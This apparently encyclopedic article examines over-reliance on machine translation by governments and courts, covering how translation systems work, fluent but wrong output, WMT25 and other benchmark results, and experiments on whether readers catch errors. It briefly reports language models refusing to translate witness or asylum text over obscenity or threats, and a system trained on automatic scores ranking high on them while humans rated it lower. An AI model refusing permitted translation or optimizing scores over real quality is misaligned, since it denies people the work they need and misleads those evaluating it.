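# Over-reliance on machine translation in official cross-border communication

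## How machine translation works and why its errors go unseen

Machine translation is translation by software, either a dedicated translation system or a general language model like those behind chatbots. Governments, courts, border agencies and international organisations use it to communicate with people whose languages their staff do not speak. They use it to write to foreigners, as when a ministry posts visa guidance in twelve languages; to read what foreigners wrote, such as an asylum statement or a judgment from another country's court; and to talk with foreigners, as when a border officer speaks into a phone and the phone plays the question in Pashto. The same situations arise within multilingual countries, and some of the best evidence comes from there.

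*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) divides the uses of machine translation into three traditional categories: dissemination, for text that others will read; assimilation, for getting the gist of a foreign text; and communication, for live exchange. Under this scheme, dissemination demands higher quality, while readers who want the gist can tolerate rough text. Official work does not fit that distinction well. A caseworker with a translated asylum statement is reading for content, much like someone browsing foreign news, but the translation of one verb can decide whether the applicant has a right to stay.

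### From source sentence to output

*How neural machine translation works* (Pérez-Ortiz, Forcada and Sánchez-Martínez, 2022) describes how dedicated systems, which only translate, process a sentence. The software splits the source sentence into words or fragments of words and assigns each one a long list of numbers, called its embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. A network called the encoder then adjusts each list based on the rest of the sentence, so that "season" has different numbers in a sentence about summer and in one about a television series. The weights that determine how much each neighbouring word counts are called attention.

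Another network, the decoder, builds the translation one word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word in the target vocabulary, using the encoded source and the target words it has already produced. Pérez-Ortiz and his co-authors give the example of translating "My grandpa baked bread in his oven daily" into Spanish. To produce the first word, *mi*, the decoder might put 60% of its attention on "My", 30% on "his" and 10% on "grandpa". *Mi* then becomes part of the input for the next word, and so on until the decoder produces an end marker. Always choosing the most likely next word can commit the system to a poor opening, so many systems use beam search, which carries several partial translations forward and keeps those with the highest overall probability.

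For a source sentence X and a translation Y made up of the words y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

$$P(Y\mid X)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1},X)$$

Developers train the network on up to millions of sentences paired with existing translations, repeatedly making small changes to its internal weights to make those translations as probable as possible. Training optimizes only this probability, so meaning matters only to the extent that a faithful translation is also more probable given the source sentence.

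Toral (2025), in *How Machine Translation Works*, explains that dedicated translation systems learn from sentence pairs, while a general language model first learns to continue text and then goes through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and suitable answers. After the first stage alone, a model given "teach me how to bake bread" may well continue with "in a home oven", which is likely text but doesn't answer the request. Toral describes language models as much more flexible than dedicated systems and their translations as less literal. Less literal translations are often better, but they are harder to compare with the original word by word.

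The two families now overlap. The Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a translation model built from a general one, Gemma 3. The team trained it on human translations and many translations generated by another model, then used reinforcement learning, in which scoring programs rate the outputs and training adjusts the model to score higher. One of those programs penalised wording that did not sound like a native speaker's. In the recommended prompt, users tell the model it is a professional translator and ask for the translation "without any additional explanations or commentary".

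*Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) lists output in the wrong language, refusals to translate and irrelevant text among the ways language models fail at translation. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), Vasileva and Sim, who work at the translation vendor Language Weaver, found refusals that cited obscenity, threatening language or copyright. Witness statements and asylum claims routinely contain threats. But when a model refuses, the official at least knows that there is no translation.

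### Why the errors read well

Suppose a German immigration office writes *Sie müssen nicht ausreisen* ("you do not have to leave the country"), and the software translates it as "You must not leave the country." *Müssen* and *nicht* closely match the English words "must" and "not", but "must not" expresses a prohibition, so a statement that leaving is not required becomes a ban on leaving.

Fluency is how natural a translation reads, regardless of what the original said. Adequacy is how fully and correctly it carries the original's meaning. If a letter saying "You do not have to leave the country" is translated as "You must not leave the country", the translation is fluent but inadequate, because it turns a release from an obligation into a ban. A critical error is one that could change a decision, a right, an obligation or a person's safety. The error in this letter is critical because it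 could, for example, lead the recipient to cancel a flight to her father's funeral.

The decoder's design explains why such sentences read fluently. The lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) describe it as "really nothing but a language model", except that its predictions also depend on the source sentence. When the source gives weak guidance, because a word is rare or the training data held little of the language, the decoder still has to produce something, and it can still predict which words usually follow others in English. The translation therefore drifts from the original before its grammar suffers, if the grammar suffers at all.

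Older systems sometimes repeated one word down the page, an error anyone could see. Vasileva and Sim report that text added by language models is often fluent and much harder to catch. In one of their examples, the English source read "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" and the Dutch output named the programme as North Korea's. The addition may have been correct, but it would be a serious matter in a diplomatic note, where the drafters may have deliberately avoided naming anyone.

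A fluent error can change the meaning of a sentence without adding anything to it. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on translation from Sinhala into English, uses the term "fluent hallucinations" for grammatical output with inverted logic or a word replaced by its opposite. In low-resource languages, which have little digital text for systems to learn from, the entire output can be invented. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found three kinds of invention in translations from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages: text with no connection to the source, text on the right topic that matched nothing in the source sentence, and real translations with extra content. Some inventions were based on a single key word. For conversational medical material, the output for the entire set was in many cases invented. On-topic inventions are the worst of these for an official, because a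 nurse's question about fever that is translated as a different sentence about fever raises no suspicion.

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, gave the split between the two qualities a mathematical form. They define accuracy by comparing each output with the source, with a reference translation or with both. Naturalness they define for a system's output as a whole:

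$$N(Q)=-D(Q_y,R_y)$$

Here Q_y is the distribution of the system's output, R_y is the distribution of ordinary text in the target language, and D is a distance that equals zero only when the two are identical. The formula does not include the source text, so a program that printed random sentences from English newspapers could score as perfectly natural without translating anything.

They then define A(N) as the best accuracy any system can reach while its naturalness is at least N, and prove that A(N) never rises as N rises. They argue that in practically all realistic cases it falls. Their example is the German sentence *Meine Lehrerin ist nett*. "My teacher is nice" is normal English but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd. The tradeoff applies only to systems that are already close to the best achievable combination of accuracy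 and naturalness. A mediocre system can improve on both at once, as happened for years. The result also concerns whole systems, and plenty of single sentences are both accurate and natural. Still, a developer who rewards naturalness in a strong system may be making it less accurate, and the people who read the output will notice only that it sounds more natural.

Human evaluators of TranslateGemma found a similar problem. From Japanese into English, the specialised model did worse than the general model it was built from because it mistranslated names, although it made fewer errors of other kinds. The TranslateGemma report does not attribute the decline to the naturalness reward, and other causes are possible. In a visa file or an arrest warrant, however, fewer errors of other kinds would not make up for mistranslated names.

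### Who is able to check

For a long time, the standard professional practice was for a person to check machine translation before it reached the reader. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) describes how that changed once the general public could use the tools directly. Most users now see raw output, which is machine translation that no person has checked against the original. An office sends raw output when it mails the "must not leave" letter exactly as the software produced it. Post-editing is the correction of raw output by someone who reads both languages, such as a clerk who changes "must not" to "do not have to" before the letter goes out. Human review is the broader term for any check against the original by a person competent in both languages.

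A reader who knows only one of the two languages can judge a translation's fluency but has no direct way to judge its adequacy. An official who writes to foreigners knows what the original says but cannot read the translation, while the recipient can read the translation but either has no original or cannot understand it. An official who reads foreign documents has only the translation to go on. When two people talk through a translation device, both have this problem, and each hears smooth sentences in a language they know. Carpuat and her co-authors cite studies in which people in such exchanges misread their partner's intentions, or could not tell whether the other person or the software had caused a breakdown. In a border interview, an answer that does not fit the question can look like evasion.

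Context helps to some degree. Carpuat and colleagues also cite evidence that people who know only one language can interpret and even repair machine output when they have background knowledge or several alternative translations. A caseworker, for example, will spot a date of birth that makes the applicant older than his mother. This works when the error contradicts something the reader already knows, but a mistranslation that reads "You must not leave the country" does not.

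One of the two technical substitutes in use for a bilingual reader is back-translation, which means translating the output back into the original language to see whether the meaning survived. For example, a clerk feeds in the mistranslation "You must not leave the country" and gets *Sie müssen nicht ausreisen* ("You do not have to leave the country"), which is exactly what the office wrote. The second translation has repeated the confusion in reverse and hidden it. A sound translation can also come back garbled because the second translation failed. Carpuat and colleagues cite an experiment in which back-translation raised users' confidence without changing the quality of the text.

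Quality estimation software predicts how good a translation is without a human reference translation. For example, a program gives the "must not leave" letter 91 out of 100, and the office's system sends it. Such programs learn from past human ratings, so they can miss new kinds of error. Vasileva and Sim noticed that their own company's models rated some translations as good when they deserved a lower grade, and traced part of the discrepancy to fluent additions. They also tried a detector that pairs source and target words and flags stretches of the translation with no match in the source. Flagging every unpaired word would cause too many false alarms, so the detector reacts only to runs of two or three and misses single-word additions.

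### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means acting on a translation that one should have rejected or checked. Appropriate reliance means accepting good translations and rejecting or checking bad ones. An office that deports someone based on an unchecked machine translation has over-relied on it even if the translation happened to be right, because the stakes called for a check. Officials can also under-use the tool, for example by refusing to use a phone to translate when asking a lost child's name.

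Institutions get there in three ways, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes no one's job includes checking a machine translation against the original. For example, software retranslates a web page whenever the English version changes, or a case system attaches an English translation to each foreign document on arrival. Staff may not even know that they are reading machine output. A manager can fix this by assigning the check to someone competent.

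In other offices someone does check the translation, but that person cannot read the source language. They read the English carefully, find it clear, and tick the box marked "translation reviewed". More care will not help, because the evidence of error is in the source text. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) found that readers who did not know the source language over-relied on machine translation more because they had no way to evaluate it than because they were confident in it.

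Other reviewers know both languages but have too little time. A reviewer with forty pages due by noon reads the translation, glances at the original where the wording seems awkward, and signs. Fluent text seldom seems awkward, so nothing prompts the reviewer to look for errors they could find. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for contrary evidence, probably does the most harm in this situation. An early pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), found that users reacted more strongly to clumsy wording than to wrong meaning.

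### When every version is the law

In most official uses, an original exists and takes precedence over the translation. If a caseworker reads a foreign witness statement in English translation for its gist and the translation has a mistake, the original is still in the file. Anyone who doubts the translation can have a competent reader check it against the original and correct the mistake, though it may already have caused harm.

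Some official texts have no original that prevails over its translations. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make and interpret treaties, provides that where a treaty is authentic in several languages, each version has equal authority unless the parties have agreed that one prevails. The same principle applies to European Union legislation in the Union's official languages and to Canada's federal statutes in English and French. Translators may well have produced one version from another, but neither takes precedence on that basis once the legislature or the treaty parties have adopted both.

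Suppose a regulation allows an appeal within thirty days of receiving a decision, but a translation error in another language version changes this to thirty days from its dispatch. Both versions are legally binding, so an applicant who follows the one in her own language may still be late under the other. A court has to compare the versions and look for a reading that reconciles them, usually by asking what the rule was for, because it cannot simply strike out the second wording as a mistranslation. It may settle on a meaning that readers of one version could not have guessed. Until a court rules or the legislature issues a correction, officials in different places can apply different deadlines while quoting the regulation accurately.

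## Tests of translation systems on official text

WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, runs the main public comparison of translation systems. Research groups and companies translate the same unseen documents, and people who know both languages score the translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compares 60 systems, including three online translation services and language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. People scored translations in 16 language pairs. The English source texts contained 332 segments (about 37,000 words), and roughly half of them went to the scorers.

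None of the test material was official text. The English material consisted of opinion columns, social media threads, an amateur story and YouTube clips, and the organisers picked difficult passages where they had enough to choose from. Published official text is also hard to use in tests, because the training data that the organisers recommend includes European Parliament proceedings and United Nations documents. A system asked to translate an old resolution may therefore be reproducing the official translation.

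*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, September 2026) tests newer systems. The collection has 3,456 examples across 109 languages, each accepted only if most of the systems tried got it wrong. A program checks each translation against one or more written rules that a correct translation must satisfy. On 911 text examples, the best of 29 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed between 37% and 44%, depending on which program did the checking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed between 28% and 36%. Because contributors looked for failures, these results don't show how often the systems mistranslate ordinary letters, and the collection is more useful as a catalogue of what still goes wrong.

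### How annotators mark and weigh errors

For 14 of the 16 language pairs, the WMT25 scorers used Error Span Annotation. The scorer compares the source with the translation, highlights each error, and labels it minor or major. The scorer then rates the whole segment from 0 to 100, and a system's result is the average of its segment scores.

The other two pairs, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, used Multidimensional Quality Metrics. Here annotators also assign each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, but they give no overall score. A formula computes it from fixed weights:

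$$\text{score}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}w_e$$

The sum is over all errors e, w is the weight for an error's severity and category, and n is the number of segments. A translation with no errors scores zero.

Suppose two systems translate a ten-paragraph letter refusing a residence permit. System A's English is stiff throughout ("the decision has been taken at 3 March"), and the annotator marks one minor error in each paragraph and gives each 90. System B translates nine paragraphs flawlessly, and the annotator gives each 100. In the tenth, it gives the appeal deadline as thirty days instead of three, and the annotator gives that paragraph 0.

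$$A=\frac{10\times 90}{10}=90\qquad B=\frac{9\times 100+0}{10}=90$$

Systems A and B tie, although only B's letter contains a critical error. The person who receives A's letter finds it clumsy but appeals in time, while the recipient of B's letter appeals on day twenty, which is too late.

Zero is also a harsh score for a hundred-word paragraph with one wrong number. If the annotator gives it 70, B's average rises to 97 and B wins. B also wins under the other method. With a weight of one for a minor error and five for a major one, A would score −1 and B −0.5. Neither method has a category above "major", which covers both a garbled street name and a lost right of appeal. An office choosing a system for decision letters needs a count of critical errors as well as the average.

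### Machines against professional translators

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the machine systems, alone or tied, in 14 of the 16 language pairs. For 15 pairs, the annotators also scored translations by professional agencies alongside the machine translations, and the human version finished in the top group in only six. The table gives average scores out of 100 for selected pairs.

| Languages | Best machine | Human translation | Scorers |
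|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 | Professional translators |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 | Professional translators |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 | Professional translators or linguists |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 | Professional translators or linguists |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 | One annotator |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 | Paid crowd workers |
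| English to Serbian | 94.2 | 88.7 | Paid crowd workers |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 | Paid crowd workers |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 | Paid crowd workers |

Taken at face value, a machine beat a professional in most of these languages. There are reasons to doubt that the comparison was fair. Different agencies supplied the human versions, and Kocmi and colleagues caution that these did not necessarily get the checking that a sworn translation would. For Russian, two automatic judges rated the human version the worst of the thirteen they examined, which suggests a weak translation as much as a strong machine. (The same judges also marked down the Icelandic human version, which the annotators put ten points ahead of any machine, so their opinion is not worth a great deal.)

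The choice of scorers may have mattered more. Professional translators or linguists scored six of the fifteen pairs that had a human version, and the human version reached the top group in five of them. Crowd workers or a university's mix of linguists, researchers and students scored the other nine, and the human version reached the top group in one. The pairs differ in other ways, and machines are weaker in Icelandic and Estonian whoever does the scoring. But the pattern would fit if professional translators notice more of the differences between a good translation and one that only reads smoothly.

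One researcher with translation experience re-annotated nine versions of 40 documents from the Serbian results. In the original scoring, crowd workers had missed some non-existent words and marked some correct passages as errors. On the second scoring, Anthropic's Claude 4 fell from 85.9 to 63.2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 93.8 to 82.8. The human translation stayed at about 87, half a point behind Gemini. The second scoring is one person's judgement on 40 documents, but a drop of more than twenty points for a leading system is a reason for caution about the official table.

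The next round of tests will not settle how machines compare with human translators. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the round's findings as the opening paper of a conference in Budapest in November 2026. WMT (2026) plans to have people score 23 language directions, but it encourages translators to produce the human versions by correcting machine output, which makes the two hard to compare. Many language pairs will have no human version at all. In the companion task on automatic scoring, some reference translations will be machine output that a program has selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026).

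Officials can reasonably conclude from these tests that the best systems of 2025 translated general text in widely used languages about as well as an ordinary translation agency. None of the tests compared the systems with a translator who had a legal glossary, a second reader and personal liability for mistakes.

### Smaller languages

Different people scored different languages, so the scores are not strictly comparable across languages, but some of the differences are too large to be explained by who did the scoring. Across all the systems scored, annotators marked an average of 0.2 major errors per segment in Japanese and 1.7 in Icelandic.

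For Icelandic, the choice of system made an even larger difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.6, GPT-4.1 68.0, one of the online services 51.8, and Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B 10.5. An authority that cannot send asylum files to an outside company may have to run a small model on its own computers, and the headline results may not apply to that model.

Machine translation can perform well in a low-resource language. In Bhojpuri, spoken in northern India and Nepal, Gemini scored 94.9 and the human translation scored 92.6. Another system in the same test, Shy-hunyuan-MT, scored 1.7.

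Kocmi and colleagues call the machine translations into Maasai, a language spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, largely unusable, and report that systems often produced Swahili, an unrelated language, instead. However, the professional human translation also scored 9.6, and the annotators' scores for the same material barely agreed (a correlation of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). Either the human translation was very poor or the scoring went wrong, so the Swahili output is firmer evidence of the systems' failure than the scores, which cannot show how far the machines fall short.

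Zouhar and colleagues also give an example closer to an exchange at a border desk, in which models had to translate "What's your name?" from Sandawe, a Tanzanian language, into Arabic. One model produced "Who are you?", another produced "Have you seen the rabbit?", and a third declined to translate. WMT25 did not include Pashto, the language of an asylum statement that was mistranslated by machine, or Dhivehi, the language of a government post that was also mistranslated by machine.

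### Speech

Spoken material got the lowest scores in most languages. When translating from English, the best system did worse on speech than on news in 11 of 12 languages, and better only in Egyptian Arabic. The gap was 1 point in Icelandic, 12 in Estonian and 14 in Italian. Speech probably scores lower because most systems translate a transcript made by speech recognition software, which may already contain misheard words.

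The recordings were YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds, many of them from lectures, interviews and documentaries. They had no interruptions, crying or speech picked up by a phone held at arm's length. Police stops and asylum interviews can have all three, and the system must also translate in both directions while people wait. The WMT25 gap is therefore probably smaller than the gap in those settings.

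### Legal and news text

Organisers of specialised tests often save money by scoring translations with software, so their results depend on how accurate the software is. At WMT25, Shy-hunyuan-MT had the highest automatic scores in all but one of the language pairs that people also scored, but people ranked it well below the top in several of them. Its developers had trained it using scores from two such programs, which probably explains much of the difference.

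In Egyptian Arabic, one system had the best automatic score, but human annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, when the task asked for the dialect. A ministry would usually want the formal variety in a letter, so the low human score is no reason to reject the system for that purpose. But it shows that automatic scoring can completely miss a problem that every annotator notices.

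Zouhar and colleagues found the same weakness in newer judges. They had six language models grade translations without giving them the rules. The six gave Gemini 3.1 Pro averages between 72 and 95, although it failed most of the examples, and all scored it above the human translations. Automatic scores are least reliable for individual paragraphs, which are what an official works with. In about a quarter of cases at WMT25, the scoring programs' placings for a paragraph were at least 60% of the ranking apart. Lavie (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, lists accurate error detection among the persistent challenges.

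The largest recent legal test used 5,000 English legal sentences, ranging from simple terms to intricate provisions, for translation into Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on six automatic measures, but no human judged the translations. The scores are a reasonable guide to which systems to try first, but they are poor evidence that any of them is safe for a contract or a statute.

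Hauksdottir and Steingrimsson tested systems on terms from the agreement that extends the European Union's single market to Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. They checked whether the systems used the established Icelandic terms in science, technology, finance and society. The WMT25 findings give the size of the test as 256 segments in one place and 300 in another. An online service came first, although it had scored too low on the general automatic ranking for people to evaluate it. GPT-4.1, which human scorers had placed joint second among the machines, came tenth. A buyer who relied on the general ranking would have discarded the system that was best on treaty terms. WMT (2025) described general translation between high-resource languages as nearly human in quality, but specialised text, including legal text, as "far from being solved", and called for a separate terminology task.

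Shirai, Kinugawa and colleagues (2025) tested news translation in *Findings of the WAT 2025 Shared Task on Japanese–English Article-level News Translation*. They used 377 pairs of articles from the Japanese agency Jiji Press and kept 100 for testing. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with a model that a broadcaster's research team had trained on such articles. The trained model scored 22.7 on BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a reference, and GPT-4o scored 13.3. Human judges of adequacy preferred GPT-4o in 67.5% of comparisons and the trained model in 5.5%. Only one team took part, and the judges compared machines only with each other, so the result is mainly evidence against BLEU as a measure of translation quality.

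### Errors that matter in official text

Error Span Annotation records how serious an error is but not what kind it is. Even broad categories such as "mistranslation" would group a wrong date with a wrong adjective. The scores therefore do not measure how often systems get dates wrong, reverse negations or alter modal verbs. The evidence on these errors comes from a few specialised tests and individual examples.

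The evidence is strongest for errors in names. A WMT25 test from English to Russian, built on 465 hand-made items, found high error rates for proper names. Zouhar and colleagues' labels include 258 for named entities. Systems can also invent a name. Gemma 4, a Google model, translated the Czech *Frnk, a byly pryč* ("Whoosh, and they were gone") into Dutch as "Frank, and they were gone". In a witness statement, this error would introduce a person who doesn't exist. Errors in titles of office are harder to notice. For example, translating the German *Staatssekretär*, a senior official below the minister, as "Secretary of State" could lead an American reader to think of the foreign minister.

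A translation can copy a number correctly and still mislead. Ethiopia's calendar runs seven or eight years behind the Gregorian one, so someone whose birth certificate gives the year 2002 is sixteen or seventeen in October 2026. A translation that copies the year without converting it makes that person appear to be an adult. Errors in quantities expressed in words are even harder to notice. One model translated a Hausa sentence about torrential rain as rain falling "in patches", an error that would be dangerous in a flood warning.

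The usual danger with negation is a reversed rule, as in the "must not leave" letter, but sometimes the difficulty is preserving an ambiguity. Zouhar and colleagues include a Latin oracle in which "never" can apply either to returning or to dying in war. Most models translated it into German with the reassuring meaning. Diplomats sometimes write an ambiguous clause because it is the only one both sides will sign, and a translation that resolves the ambiguity favors one side's reading.

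Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski tested how the WMT25 systems handle gender by having them translate 1,000 first-person English product reviews into Russian and Serbian, where the wording often reveals whether the writer is a man or a woman. Most systems preferred the masculine and none leaned towards the feminine, though seven in each language were roughly balanced overall. Systems sometimes choose the wrong gender even when the context makes it clear. Leading models used the feminine Czech word for nurse in a text about two nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record. A woman whose statement comes back to her in the masculine may reasonably doubt that it is hers. Models also make mistakes with forms of address. Korean speakers politely call an older stranger "grandmother", and most models translated this literally, which could cause an immigration file to record a stranger as a relative.

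Misused verb forms also appeared in the Russian test. A tense error can change "was a member" of a banned party to "is a member". Some verb endings also carry information that English verb forms do not. The Turkish ending *-muş* can signal that the speaker did not see the event, so a translation that leaves out a word like "apparently" can make hearsay read as eyewitness testimony.

Modal verbs distinguish duties from choices. Changing "the authority shall extend the permit" to "may extend" turns the applicant's entitlement into a matter of the authority's discretion. German *soll* in a statute usually imposes a duty with room for exceptions, so "should" is too weak and "shall" too strong. An annotator without legal training could accept either translation.

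This kind of scoring does not cover disputed place names. Japan and China call the same islands Senkaku and Diaoyu respectively, and a subtitle has to use one of the names. Both correctly identify the islands, so an annotator would not mark either as an error, although a foreign ministry might protest the choice.

### Knowing where to look

Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 people fluent in both languages to score translations of 317 examples in two rounds. In the first round, the annotators saw only the source and several translations side by side. Human translations averaged 81.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 77.0. Before the second round, the annotators were shown the rules describing what each example was testing. The human average rose to 90.8 and Gemini's fell to 68.1, widening the gap from about 4 points to about 23. Some annotators may have missed the errors the first time. Others may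 have noticed them but thought them unimportant until they read the rules, which is closer to the explanation Zouhar and colleagues suggest.

The systems also improved when their instructions included the rules, passing 90% of the examples on average, up from 7%. When they had to write the rules themselves, they passed 13%. Warning a system about a trap therefore helps, but an office can only do so for traps it already knows of, such as *soll* in a statute.

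All these annotators could read the original, and their only task was to judge the translation. A caseworker may have only the English version and a few days to make a decision. Benchmark scores don't measure whether she would question the thirty-day deadline or how she would act on it.

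## Experiments on whether people notice a wrong translation

A mistranslated deadline does harm only if the person who acts on it fails to question it. Researchers have tested how often that happens by giving people faulty translations and recording what they did with them. Some participants could read only the translation, and others only the original. Separate experiments have tested professional post-editors, who read both languages.

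### Reading a translation

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* reports an experiment with 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. Each visitor helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. Four times, the visitor saw a Spanish sentence about a place the speaker had been, and its English machine translation. The visitor judged whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two photographs showed the place, and rated their confidence in the choice. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

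The first and last of the four translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors. Each visitor was randomly assigned one kind of error. One group got broken English that did not affect the choice of photograph, such as "I looked at the children's bros in the library room", where the Spanish had *libros* (books). The rest got a wrong meaning, usually in fluent English. For example, *Había varias pantallas chicas* ("There were several small screens") became "There were several girls in glasses". For some of these visitors, the correct photograph showed a globe of screens with women in glasses on them, so they could believe the English and still choose correctly. For others, the correct photograph showed framed screens and the wrong one showed a girl in glasses, so believing the English would lead them to the wrong photograph.

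The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed errors of every kind, and misleading translations did not make their choices less accurate. The 353 with some Spanish noticed the broken English but not the wrong meanings, and they chose the wrong photograph more often when the translation was misleading. The 63 with no Spanish did not rate even the broken English significantly lower than correct translations, but an even split would put only about twenty of them in each condition, so that result needs some caution. The finding for people with some Spanish comes from far more visitors and is more relevant to public offices, where a colleague who studied the language at school may well be asked to check a translation.

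Visitors who knew more Spanish were more confident in their choices, but the type of error had no significant effect on confidence. Visitors were about as sure of their choice when the translation had misled them as when it was right. Those who saw misleading errors were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but this did not keep those without good Spanish from being misled.

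Visitors also rated their willingness to use the tool again on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.00 after wrong meanings that had no consequences, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after broken English. The differences are small, but harmless clumsy wording discouraged visitors from using the tool again at least as much as errors that sent them to the wrong place.

Officials may also be less able to recognise machine translation by its style than they expect. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), readers judged whether literary excerpts were human or machine translations and were right in 34 of 60 cases, close to guessing. After they had seen both versions of an excerpt, 8 of their 20 highly confident guesses were still wrong. In 28 of 30 comparisons, they thought the version they preferred was the human one. The experiment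 used fiction and did not test how well people find errors, but it suggests that offices should label machine translations because staff may not recognise them.

### Sending a translation

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested people who can read the original but not the translation, like an official writing to a foreign applicant. They recruited 73 people in the United States who read English fluently but little or no Spanish, and excluded one who failed the attention checks. Participants imagined passing official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 translated sentences, they chose between "Safe to share as-is" and "Needs bilingual review before sharing" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then answered both questions again with one of four aids. Each participant used the same aid throughout, with 18 people per aid.

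Ten of the translations were safe to share, although five of these had minor errors such as a misspelling. The other ten were unsafe, nine of them because of a critical error, usually an altered or missing detail. The errors were deliberate changes to good human translations, and five bilingual annotators had judged which of the resulting translations were safe.

Without an aid, participants would have sent the neighbour 73% of the good translations and 49% of the bad ones. Since they approved good translations more often, they evidently understood some of the Spanish, perhaps from numbers and words that resemble English.

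The four aids worked as follows:

- Error highlights coloured suspect words in the Spanish text according to how serious the error seemed.
- A written explanation gave a language model's assessment of the translation in no more than three sentences.
- Back-translation showed the Spanish text translated back into English by Google Translate.
- A question table listed questions about the English text, with one set of answers drawn from the original and another from the back-translation.

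| Aid | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after | Good translations approved with aid | Bad translations held back with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Every aid except the highlights significantly improved decisions. The question table had the best final result, which was significantly better than those of highlights and explanations, but not significantly better than that of back-translation. Its users had also started from a higher level. They gained 10.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for users of back-translation, so the study gives little reason to prefer the table if back-translation is already available.

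To measure appropriate reliance, Ki and colleagues weighted each decision by the participant's confidence:

$$\text{CWA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,\frac{c_i}{5}$$

Here n is the number of decisions, s is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the confidence rating. Approving a dangerous translation scores −1 with full confidence but only −0.2 with the lowest confidence. The average score rose from 0.28 to 0.49 with the question table, from 0.19 to 0.39 with back-translation, from 0.23 to 0.35 with explanations, and from 0.16 to 0.24 with highlights (the only rise that was not significant). A weakness of the measure is that anyone who is right more than half the time can usually raise their score just by reporting more confidence.

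The study also uses "over-reliance" narrowly, to mean switching from a correct decision to a wrong one after seeing the aid. This happened in 13.3% of decisions with explanations, 10.0% with highlights, 7.8% with the question table and 7.2% with back-translation. The share of bad translations that people still approved is more useful to an office, and it was 31% even with the question table.

### Back-translation

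Back-translation can hide an error by correcting it, as it did with the German letter about leaving the country. It can also introduce an error, so a sender who sees a mismatch cannot tell which of the two translations is wrong. Some errors cannot appear in the back-translation. If a Russian letter addresses a woman with masculine verb forms, the English version will not show the mistake, because English verbs do not mark gender.

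*Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) tested whether feedback on a translation helps people write messages that translate well. The 52 English-speaking participants saw web forms with a request already filled in, such as a note to a hotel, and wrote the same request in English for translation into Czech or Estonian. They could reword it as often as they liked and see how the translation changed. The interface showed different combinations of back-translation, suggested paraphrases and highlighted problem words. Participants completed 2,486 messages, and native speakers later rated the results.

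With back-translation, participants' confidence was about 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale, but the quality of the translations hardly changed. Average quality ratings were between 4.19 and 4.26 in the four set-ups with back-translation and between 4.12 and 4.17 in the four without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across all messages, the correlation between confidence and quality was only 0.14, so an office learns very little about a translation's quality by asking staff how confident they are in it.

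Participants' confidence also seemed to depend on things unrelated to translation quality. One Czech system was a smaller, faster copy of the best one. Its translations were somewhat worse, but participants trusted them just as much, possibly because they appeared quickly.

Rewording the English sometimes improved the translation. "I teach my son English" came out in Czech as a statement about teaching an Englishman, and adding the word "language" fixed it. But when a participant writing about an ID changed "has expired" to "is out of date", the Czech became ungrammatical and described the card as old-fashioned. Someone who reads no Czech has to guess whether a rewording has made the translation better or worse.

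In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested whether back-translation helps people decide not to send a bad translation. They showed 65 physicians 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, which Google Translate had translated into Chinese. None of the physicians knew Chinese. The physicians first decided without help whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They then repeated the task, 35 of them with back-translation and 30 with quality estimation. Three bilingual physicians had judged how accurate each translation was and how much harm it could do.

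The table shows how many physicians made the right decision about five of the sentences.

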